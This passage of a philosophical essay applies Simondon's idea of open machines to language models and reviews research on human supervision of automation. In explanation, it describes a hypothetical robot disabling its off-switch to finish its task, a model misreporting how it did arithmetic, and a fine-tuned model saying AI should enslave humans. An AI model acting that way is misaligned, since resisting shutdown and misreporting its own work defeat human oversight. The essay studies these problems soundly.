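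Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions raises a further difficulty, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that this will happen on the way (the numbers are invented). The robot then succeeds 90% of the time if it leaves its switch alone, and always if it disables the switch first. A program that only compares 0.9 with 1 will disable the switch. It doesn't need an instinct of self-preservation to do this, though Zador and LeCun are right that it has none.

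Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They considered a machine that is uncertain what its user wants. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of costing 10:

| What the machine does | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
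| Lets the user decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The machine does best by leaving the switch alone, because the user will stop it only when the action would do harm. If the machine assigned the action a value of 10 with no uncertainty, it would gain nothing by waiting and would lose something if users sometimes pressed the switch by mistake. In Simondon's terms, the remedy is to leave a margin of indeterminacy in the machine's goal, so that information from a person can still affect it. The calculation assumes that the user knows what is best and has time to answer, so Wiener's worry about speed remains.

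None of this proves the largest fears. The boat could do no harm outside its game, and Knight's staff did eventually stop the orders. Arguing from such cases to a catastrophe for humanity requires assuming systems that are far more capable, have wide access to the world and are hard to switch off. People can reasonably disagree about how likely that is, but their disagreement is about engineering and politics. Invoking the robot myth can't settle it, because Wiener's argument doesn't depend on that myth.

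### What people who know more about AI think of it

Simondon's claim that fear and worship of machines both rest on a misunderstanding of them can be tested. The most relevant work is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel. They used data from 27 countries and six further studies to compare how much people knew about AI with how willing they were to use it. People who knew less were typically more receptive, although most people surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite.

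Those people tended to rate AI as less capable and less ethical, and they were more afraid of its effect on humanity. The best explanation for their interest was that AI seemed magical to them and filled them with awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The pattern did not hold for tasks that didn't seem to need such qualities.

The attraction these people felt is very close to the magic Simondon found in the washing machine. The result fits his 1958 introduction less well, because there he found fear in the general culture and worship among people who know machines, whereas in these studies the people who knew least were both more fearful and more attracted. Tully and colleagues didn't assign people to know more or less about AI, so some other difference between them may explain part of the pattern. Being willing to let a chatbot write a poem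 is also much weaker than the worship Simondon described.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more complicated pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

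Over-reliance is also hard to cure by explaining how the machine works. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of secondary-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text made no significant difference. The students who had read it did ignore more of the *correct* suggestions, so they had become more suspicious but no better at judging which suggestions to trust. But one text provides very little of the technical culture that Simondon wanted to start teaching in early childhood.

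Experts are the hardest case for Simondon. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Knowledge may remove fear, but optimists may also be more likely to go into AI, or people may think well of what pays their salary. The result also fits Simondon's remark that those who know machines are the ones who come to revere them.

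Fear persists among experts too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. These are guesses about something that has never happened, and most of the researchers contacted didn't reply. But the respondents build learning systems for a living, so if their fear is mistaken, it isn't because they think a machine is a painted figure with a soul.

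## Whether machine learning systems are open machines

Simondon wrote a few lines about calculating machines and nothing about programs that learn from data, so any verdict on whether a language model is an open machine extends his ideas to something he never described. Jamil Alioui, a philosopher who also studied computer science, has examined whether they can be extended that far. In *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon* (2025), he points out that Simondon offered no philosophy of language or logic either, and explains why this gap is more than an oversight.

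Calculating with a sign requires the sign to be finished beforehand and to stay the same throughout. Simondon, however, defined a technical object by its genesis, which continues as long as people keep inventing it. A finished sign that people merely use was closer to what he called alienation. A machine that only manipulates finished signs therefore fits his philosophy badly.

In a companion volume, Alioui compares digital computers with analogue ones, which engineers program by plugging cables between units that add, multiply or integrate. To study how a car bounces on its springs, they connect the units until the circuit follows the same equations as the springs, and a voltage then rises and falls as the car would. Programming completes an analogue computer, which can't run without it, whereas a digital computer has to work before anyone can program it, and nobody can edit a program's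 text while it is running. Ferrarato (2019), in *Philosophie prospective du logiciel*, describes the computer as a machine with a margin of indeterminacy, whose infinite possibilities people restrict by writing code. Alioui replies that a digital computer has a great many possibilities, but not infinitely many, and that her description would suit an analogue machine.

He is right about infinity, but Simondon praised calculating machines for having *vast* possibilities, and a large finite margin still counts. The point about running programs is also less decisive for learning systems, because their behaviour depends mostly on numbers that the program reads and that another program can change.

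One of Alioui's own examples suggests that Simondon's concepts do apply to digital hardware. A small computer with 65,536 memory cells uses sixteen wires to carry the number of the cell it needs. If the lower half of the cells are on a permanent memory chip and the upper half on an erasable one, the sixteenth wire can also switch between the two chips. The wire then has two functions, like a cooling fin that also stiffens a cylinder head.

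### Four questions to ask of a machine

Since Simondon used "open" in several senses, one test isn't enough. His texts suggest four questions:

- **Response:** does outside information change what the machine does while it is running? Simondon ranked machines by this in his 1958 introduction.
- **Revision:** does what the machine takes in change its structure, so that it works differently afterwards? He thought living memory does this and calculating machines do not.
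- **Repair:** can people understand the machine, mend it and add to it? This is the openness he described in *Technical Mentality*.
- **Problems:** does it pose problems or only solve the ones people give it? Simondon thought that only living beings have problems at all.

The argument of the introduction depends only on whether a machine responds. A relay does, although its structure never changes. The machines Simondon admired did not set themselves problems to solve, so anyone who calls a language model closed because it has no aims of its own is using a standard that he never applied to machines.

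### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build and run it roughly like this:

1. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It measures the error with Shannon's −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right token. Large models go through this for trillions of tokens.
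2. People or other programs then rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.
3. At release, the developer fixes the weights. Everyone who uses that version gets the same numbers.
4. When a user types a prompt, the software turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the model mixes each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings".
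5. The model produces a score for every token on the list. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.
6. Some models can also use tools. The model writes a request in a set format, for example for a thermometer reading, and ordinary software fetches the reading and adds it to the text.
7. Later, the developer or a customer may resume training on new examples, which is known as fine-tuning and changes the weights again.

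Once the model is running, outside information enters through the prompt and the tools. The margin is enormous. A model with room for 100,000 tokens, each chosen from a list of 100,000, has 10<sup>500,000</sup> possible inputs, although it will respond to many of them in the same way. The calculating machine with three free switches had eight responses. The text can also change the task. Suppose a user writes that the plural of "blick" is "blickun" and the plural of "torv" is "torvun", and asks for the plural of "sarn". A good model will answer "sarnun", though no programmer wrote that rule.

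By the standard of the 1958 introduction, a language model is not a pure automaton. This is a low standard, since a thermostat also meets it, but it is enough to refute the claim that language models simply run through a predetermined course.

### Why randomness isn't openness

The random draw in a language model isn't enough to show that the model is open, though people sometimes cite it as evidence. The draw leaves part of the operation undetermined, so the same question can produce different answers, but a machine doesn't take in information just because its behaviour varies.

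Suppose the text so far is "The bearing is hot, so the operator should", and only three words are possible. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the software spreads the probability among them. The software divides each score *s* by the temperature *T*, and the probability of each word is e<sup>*s*/*T*</sup> divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three words. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 (invented for the example), the results are:

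| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| wait | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| sing | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The uncertainty about the next word, calculated with Shannon's formula, is about 0.64 bits at the lower temperature and 1.20 bits at the higher one. Raising the temperature nearly doubles the uncertainty but gives the model no information about the bearing, the operator or anything else outside it.

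Suppose the temperature stays at 1 and the user adds that the plant supplies a hospital with no other source of power. If the scores for "stop" and "wait" change places, "wait" has a probability of 0.67 and "stop" has 0.24. The uncertainty is still 1.20 bits, but the answer now depends on a fact about the world, which is what Simondon wanted from a margin of indeterminacy. Random draws alone do not respond to such facts, and are more like the erratic switching of a relay with worn contacts.

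Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, view chance more favourably. They trace some of these models' unpredictability to the way computers round numbers. On most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A large system splits such sums among many processors that may finish in any order, so the results can differ slightly. Georgii and colleagues connect this indeterminism with open-endedness and artificial life, and in their subtitle call it an unintentional step toward open-ended intelligence.

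An experiment by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab makes that hard to accept for the models people use now. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), they switched off the random draw and asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The main cause was the varying number of requests the server was handling at once, which changed the order of the additions. When He's team made the order independent of the load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

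So the server's load had affected the answers from outside the conversation, but it carries no information about where Feynman was born. The model was sensitive to its surroundings without being informed by them. Chance can still be useful when something tests the results and keeps the good ones, as in Ashby's homeostat, but the openness then comes from the testing.

### Can use change the weights?

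If you spend an afternoon explaining to a chatbot how your boiler works, the next conversation still starts from the same weights. Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, but this is more like leaving a logbook for a new engineer every day than like training one engineer. Simondon's complaint that nothing of the homeostat's earlier form remains once it switches applies fairly well here.

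Fine-tuning does change the model's structure, and it can use the model's earlier inputs, for example when a company trains the next version on conversations with the last one. But people decide when to fine-tune and which conversations to use, so the model hasn't revised itself.

Researchers have begun to shorten this loop. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own notes on what followed from it, and then train on those notes. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone and 32.7% when it hadn't trained on it at all. The researchers had also rewarded the model for writing notes that led to better answers, so it had learned to some extent how to learn. This is modest evidence that content can become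 code in a language model, as Simondon said it does in living memory. A serious weakness of the method is that the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) object in *Glamour muscles* that an algorithm may alter some of its own constraints, but somebody has specified in advance which ones, and the algorithm can't alter that specification. The objection applies to the experiment on self-adapting models, where the researchers chose the training procedure and the questions that decided the reward. Beaulieu and Kriegman contrast such systems with living things, which can come to detect something they previously had no means of detecting. An image classifier will never become sensitive to temperature unless somebody gives it a thermometer, even if temperature would help it classify images.

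This describes current systems accurately, but it may be too strict as a test. People can't choose how their nerve cells strengthen connections either, and nobody concludes that they can't learn. Beaulieu and Kriegman would reply that evolution, given time, did produce eyes in animals that had none. That is true of lineages, but no individual animal has grown a new kind of sense because it needed one. If lineages count for animals, it is unclear why they shouldn't count for models, whose developers have added images, sound and tools from one version to the next. The difference is that engineers made those additions, but Simondon described engines as lineages too, and he didn't think the engineers' part in them made the engines closed.

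A long trial could settle how far deployed models can revise themselves. A model in a hospital laboratory, for instance, could keep training on its own work for a year without anyone choosing the training examples. If it ended the year better at tasks nobody had listed at the start, and no worse at its old ones, it would have passed the test of revision in any sense that matters to users. It would pass Beaulieu and Kriegman's stricter version only if it had also begun to use a source of information that nobody had connected for it.

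### Can people understand and repair it?

Ferrarato observes that most people can't take apart the machines they use every day or read the code of their software, and she considers Simondon's 1958 diagnosis still correct. With ordinary software, though, somebody can read the code. A language model's developers can read the short program that runs it, but most of what the model does depends on its weights, which nobody wrote.

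Publishing the weights therefore helps less than publishing a program's code would. In August 2025 OpenAI let anyone download a model with about 117 billion weights. Reading them at one a second would take about 3,700 years, and hardly any of them would mean anything alone. But a hospital, for example, can still run the model on its own computers, fine-tune it on its own records and keep using it if the company closes. In Simondon's terms, open weights make a model much easier to extend and somewhat easier to repair, but almost as hard to understand as before. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, also publish their training data and code, which lets other researchers check where a particular behaviour came from.

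Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model produced "Sacramento", as they expected. This is good evidence that they had found a working part.

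Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. Anyone who hopes to interpret such machines to other people therefore can't rely on what the machines write about themselves. The researchers reported that their own method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

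Fine-tuning a model to repair one behaviour can also change unrelated ones. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. Some of the answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

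Simondon's idea of concretization helps explain why this happens. The same weights in a trained network take part in many operations, so a change made for one purpose affects others. If concretization means that the parts of a machine serve several functions and depend closely on one another, a trained network is about as concrete as a machine can be. Alioui would probably resist this. He criticises the philosopher Yuk Hui for applying the term to data formats, which become more explicit as they develop, whereas Simondon's concrete engine merges its functions. But a trained network merges its functions too, so that particular objection doesn't apply. This merging also makes a trained network a very poor example of the object Simondon recommended in *Technical Mentality*, which combines durable parts with cheap, replaceable ones.

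Interpretability would make language models open to repair if an engineer could find the part responsible for a fault, change it, and predict, before testing, what else the change would affect. Mechanics have met this standard for fuses for more than a century, but the Dallas experiment meets it for only one sentence.

### Who sets the problem?

Many researchers define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, object that this definition takes the agent, its environment and its goals as given, although all three first had to come into existence. Setting a goal means defining a problem, and they hold that general intelligence begins with forming or identifying problems.

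Weinbaum and Veitas's best argument is that the usual definition of intelligence can't explain how an agent comes to have a perspective from which some results matter more than others. Even an agent with a universal goal that includes all others would need such a perspective to act, because whatever it did for one part of the goal would damage another part. It can't melt down a bell for the metal and also ring it. They call the process that forms a perspective "open-ended intelligence". Drawing on the theory of individuation, they think a network of interacting parts could in principle carry out this process, which makes them more hopeful about machines than Simondon was. But by their account, a language model that only reduced its prediction error on text that people chose would fall short, since its goal was there from the start.

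Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, thinks no algorithm will do better. He compares algorithms with living things in three respects. Organisms build and maintain themselves, and so have at least one goal that nobody gave them, to stay alive. The physical and the symbolic are inseparable in organisms, whereas engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and most problems are undefined. An algorithm's small world consists only of its instructions, computing environment and data, all of them well defined.

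Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else, however indirectly people have specified its task. A bacterium, by contrast, swims towards sugar without anyone instructing it to, and sugar matters to it because it will die without any. A language model can write an excellent paragraph about hunger, but nothing in that paragraph affects whether the model goes on existing.

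This is a strong case against saying that language models have purposes in the way organisms do. Simondon would have agreed with most of it, but he still called some machines open.

Jaeger's claims about ability have held up less well. He wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, and that a purely syntactic system has no double meanings. Current chatbots can explain why a pun is funny, and if you ask one for the best route to "the bank", it may ask which kind you mean. Jaeger can call this mimicry, but if mimicry can include anything a model might do, the term is a claim about what models are and can't be used to predict what they can't do.

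New mathematical results by AI systems seem to be the most direct evidence on whether machines only solve the problems people give them. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program. A separate evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next prompts. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, takes 49.

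Nobody knew that solution beforehand, so the system didn't just look it up in its training data. Random changes helped it find the solution because the evaluator discarded the ones that didn't help. But people had chosen the problem and written the evaluator, which made the problem unusually well defined. In that respect, AlphaEvolve worked in the small world that Jaeger describes. The same would be true of a system that proved a far more famous conjecture, if a mathematician had picked the conjecture.

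It is unfair to require a machine to start from nothing. Most doctoral students get their topic from a supervisor, and a good student shows independence by coming back in a year with a better question. A comparable test would give a model the literature of a field of mathematics and ask it for questions, without saying which would count as good. Mathematicians who didn't know where the questions came from would later judge whether they had led to new research. Simondon's opponents would have a strong case if the model's questions did so as often as those of experienced mathematicians. A defender of his view could still object that somebody had asked the model for questions, but supervisors ask their students for them too.

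### Social activity or perfected automatism

Reigeluth's case for openness doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model. He starts from the usual definition of an algorithm as an exact procedure, like long division, that gives the same result every time and can be carried out without thinking. But he argues that the value of a learning algorithm depends partly on outputs that nobody expected and that let others act, decide or classify. Such a machine not only works but also takes part in a social activity and helps to shape it.

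Reigeluth compares a procedure with a recipe. A recipe is useless to someone with no sense of how dough should feel, and cooks who have that sense change the dish as they go. The activity sets norms for behaviour that in turn keeps changing the activity. Reigeluth wants to understand algorithmic learning in this way, as far from automatism as possible. He was writing in 2017, before today's kind of chatbot existed, and such chatbots fit his argument better than the systems he knew.

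Others have since made similar arguments about newer systems. *AI after Simondon* (Iapaolo, Aires and Rella, 2026) reports on a conference panel that treated AI more as an unfolding process than as a set of bounded systems. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that a reply is never just the product of the model, and that neither the machine nor the person produces meaning alone. It sensibly adds that this doesn't make every exchange an individuation in Simondon's strict sense.

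Models learn from what people write, and there is some evidence that people also pick up habits from models. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) examined talks on the YouTube channels of academic institutions and found that speakers used words such as "delve" more often after the release of ChatGPT. Some of what those speakers say and write will end up in the training data of later models. Beaulieu and Kriegman, who are otherwise critical of language models, grant that a model that helped determine how people use language would have achieved a linguistic equivalent of having a body.

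But a dictionary does this too. Its editors record how people use words, people look the words up, and the editors record the resulting usage in the next edition. Nobody would call a printed dictionary an open machine, even though making and using dictionaries is an open activity. Reigeluth's argument likewise supports the openness of an ensemble that includes people, but leaves the model's own contribution to that openness uncertain.

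The philosopher Anne Alombert, whose edition of Simondon's extracts includes his note on machines and individuation, takes the opposing view. In *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025), she regards generative AI as automatic calculation on what people have already written, and she fears that people who hand their writing over to it will lose their own powers of expression. Her case can draw on Simondon's remark that a machine which regulates itself by its earlier results adapts by narrowing its margin of indeterminacy. A language model in training does roughly this, since every step makes the expected token more probable. On this view, it is a new and very refined kind of automaton, whose predetermined course is the average of past usage. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) gives a similar description, though it builds on the Italian philosopher Carlo Sini rather than Simondon.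 It contrasts language models, which are effective because they reproduce inherited relations between signs at scale, with the Dadaists, whose experiments exposed how hard those relations are to escape.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, gives evidence for Alombert's side. They asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with the random draw switched on. The 1,250 answers formed two main groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. The models came from different companies and varied greatly in size, so one firm's choices can't explain the result. The result also confirms that a random draw adds little variety when the probabilities already favour the same few answers.

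The experiment measured how models respond to a very short prompt, when they have the least information to work from. If a user says that the metaphor is for a retired lighthouse keeper who hates rivers, the answers will change. Together, these findings make "automaton" a fair description of a model that receives almost nothing from outside, but a poor one when a user gives the same model a lot of information.

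Neither side has yet shown what happens over several generations of models and users. Researchers could test this by putting Jiang's question to new models and their daily users every few years. Reigeluth's view would gain support if later models took up metaphors that people had coined in the meantime and their answers became more varied. If the models keep using the river metaphor and their users adopt it too, Alombert will have been right about both the people and the machines.

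## What experiments show about people supervising automation

Simondon assigned every group of machines a human coordinator without asking whether a person could do the job for hours at a time. Whether the machines are turbines or language models, the coordinator has to notice when something goes wrong, understand it and act in time. Psychologists have tested people at such work since the 1940s, with mostly discouraging results. But in most of the experiments, the participant watches the machine work, as an overseer would, rather than coordinating machines as a conductor leads an orchestra.

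### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial process plants.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with the designer, who thinks operators are unreliable and automates whatever he can. He can automate only what he can specify, so the operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

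Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for a year may control the process like a beginner when she takes over. She also needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong by then.

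Operators also need to know how the plant behaves. They learn this by trying things and seeing what happens, and they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have their skills. Operators need an up-to-date picture of the process too. Some manual operators came in 15 or 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time.

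Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it can make decisions faster and take more factors into account than a person can, nobody can check those decisions as they are made.

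The automation that fails least often gives its operators the least practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and thought nobody should build a plant without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. To prepare operators for slower failures, she suggested simulators or a short period of manual control on each shift. At one plant she knew of, the operators had reached a similar view themselves and switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present.

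Bainbridge explains how people might lose their understanding of machines once they stop working among them, an explanation Simondon needed but didn't give. But her argument also implies that his coordinator's job gets harder as machines get better at running themselves, because the coordinator has fewer chances to practise the skills it requires.

Her paper reports no experiment, but a recent hospital study tested its claim about practice. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel but still did some examinations without it. In these unaided examinations, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.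 The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. Still, the doctors were very experienced, and a few months is a short time in which to lose a skill.

### Taking over after a failure

Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have in taking over from automation. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. They compared five levels of control, from participants making every decision themselves to watching the system decide. Then the system failed and the participants had to carry on alone.

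People who had been watching took longer to make decisions and had less situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what it implies). They picked up the basic facts about as well as the others but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information, and found that the loss depended a good deal on how much control people had kept. This is fairly close to Simondon's idea that a conductor understands the music because he is playing it.

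In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A score of 1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

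| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. A display that shows which bearing is overheating leaves the operator to work out what to do, whereas an instruction to cut the load makes that decision for her. Six experiments included this change, and their average score after a failure was −0.90. Only two of the six had measured performance after a failure, though, so this figure is much less solid than it looks. Ranks also can't show how much worse people did, only that they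 did worse.

### Following a mistaken aid

People also make mistakes while automation is running if they follow its advice instead of checking for themselves. Researchers call this automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment.

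Eighty students each kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over 67 minutes, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, needed their attention. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted.

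Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They made these mistakes even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more mistakes of both kinds.

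*Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), in the magazine Aviation Today, took the study as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. But an automatist can fairly point out that in this experiment, the best-known evidence of automation bias, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it, assuming they still trusted it as much.

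Whether the aid is worth having depends on the consequences of a mistake. It is worth having if a missed event makes a truck late, but the average is the wrong measure if some of the 12 failures could crash an aeroplane.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways to reduce two kinds of mistake, following wrong recommendations and missing unannounced events. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on every recommendation. Telling students that they must check made no significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of mistake reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

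Alberdi (2009) argues that "over-reliance" covers several different causes, and that more training won't cure all of them. One of them may be a reasonable choice rather than laziness. Suppose a fault is present in 10 of every 100 checks, and the aid reports nine of the ten and never gives a false alarm. When it reports nothing, the chance of a fault is only 1 in 91. Someone with other work to do then has good reason to look less carefully, and will eventually miss a fault that the aid didn't report.

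The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that experts as well as beginners become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. In a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling some pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. Their character may explain this difference, since the researchers noticed it only afterwards and couldn't assign pilots to feel accountable.

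### Working with AI

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, collected 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

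The losses came in decision tasks, such as judging whether a hotel review is fake. In one experiment, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, showed a gain, but they made up only about a tenth of the results, and the gain could have been due to chance.

The benefit of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination tended to beat both. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. This fits Simondon's demand that the conductor know the piece as well as the players do, because somebody who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't choose between them. It also weakens the case for a human coordinator wherever the machine is now the better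 judge.

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many of the AI systems in them were simple classifiers. Trials published in 2025 and 2026 use newer systems, but often models from 2024, because a trial with doctors takes longer to run and publish than a model takes to go out of date. These trials therefore don't measure how well people supervise the strongest current models.

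The newer results are mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic cases. Clinicians using ordinary reference sources scored 75%. Others read a comparison that pointed out where their assessment and the AI's disagreed. They scored 82% when they gave their own assessment first and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over these two groups could be due to chance. The AI therefore improved the clinicians' scores, but there was no evidence that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

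Wrong advice can mislead even people trained to check it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to check its answers. For half the doctors, they put deliberate mistakes into ChatGPT's advice on three of six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate mistakes. In an earlier study, described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half the remaining mistakes.

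*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), reports a different kind of failure. Given full descriptions of ten medical situations, three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Then 1,298 people in Britain played the patient, randomly assigned either to one of these models or to a control group that could use any source. Those who asked a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. Users often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the reply. The models could take in information, but users often gave them too little, so the role of Simondon's interpreter went unfilled.

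*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment on creative work with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. People working alone with AI wrote product proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without AI. The experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

### Does taking part help?

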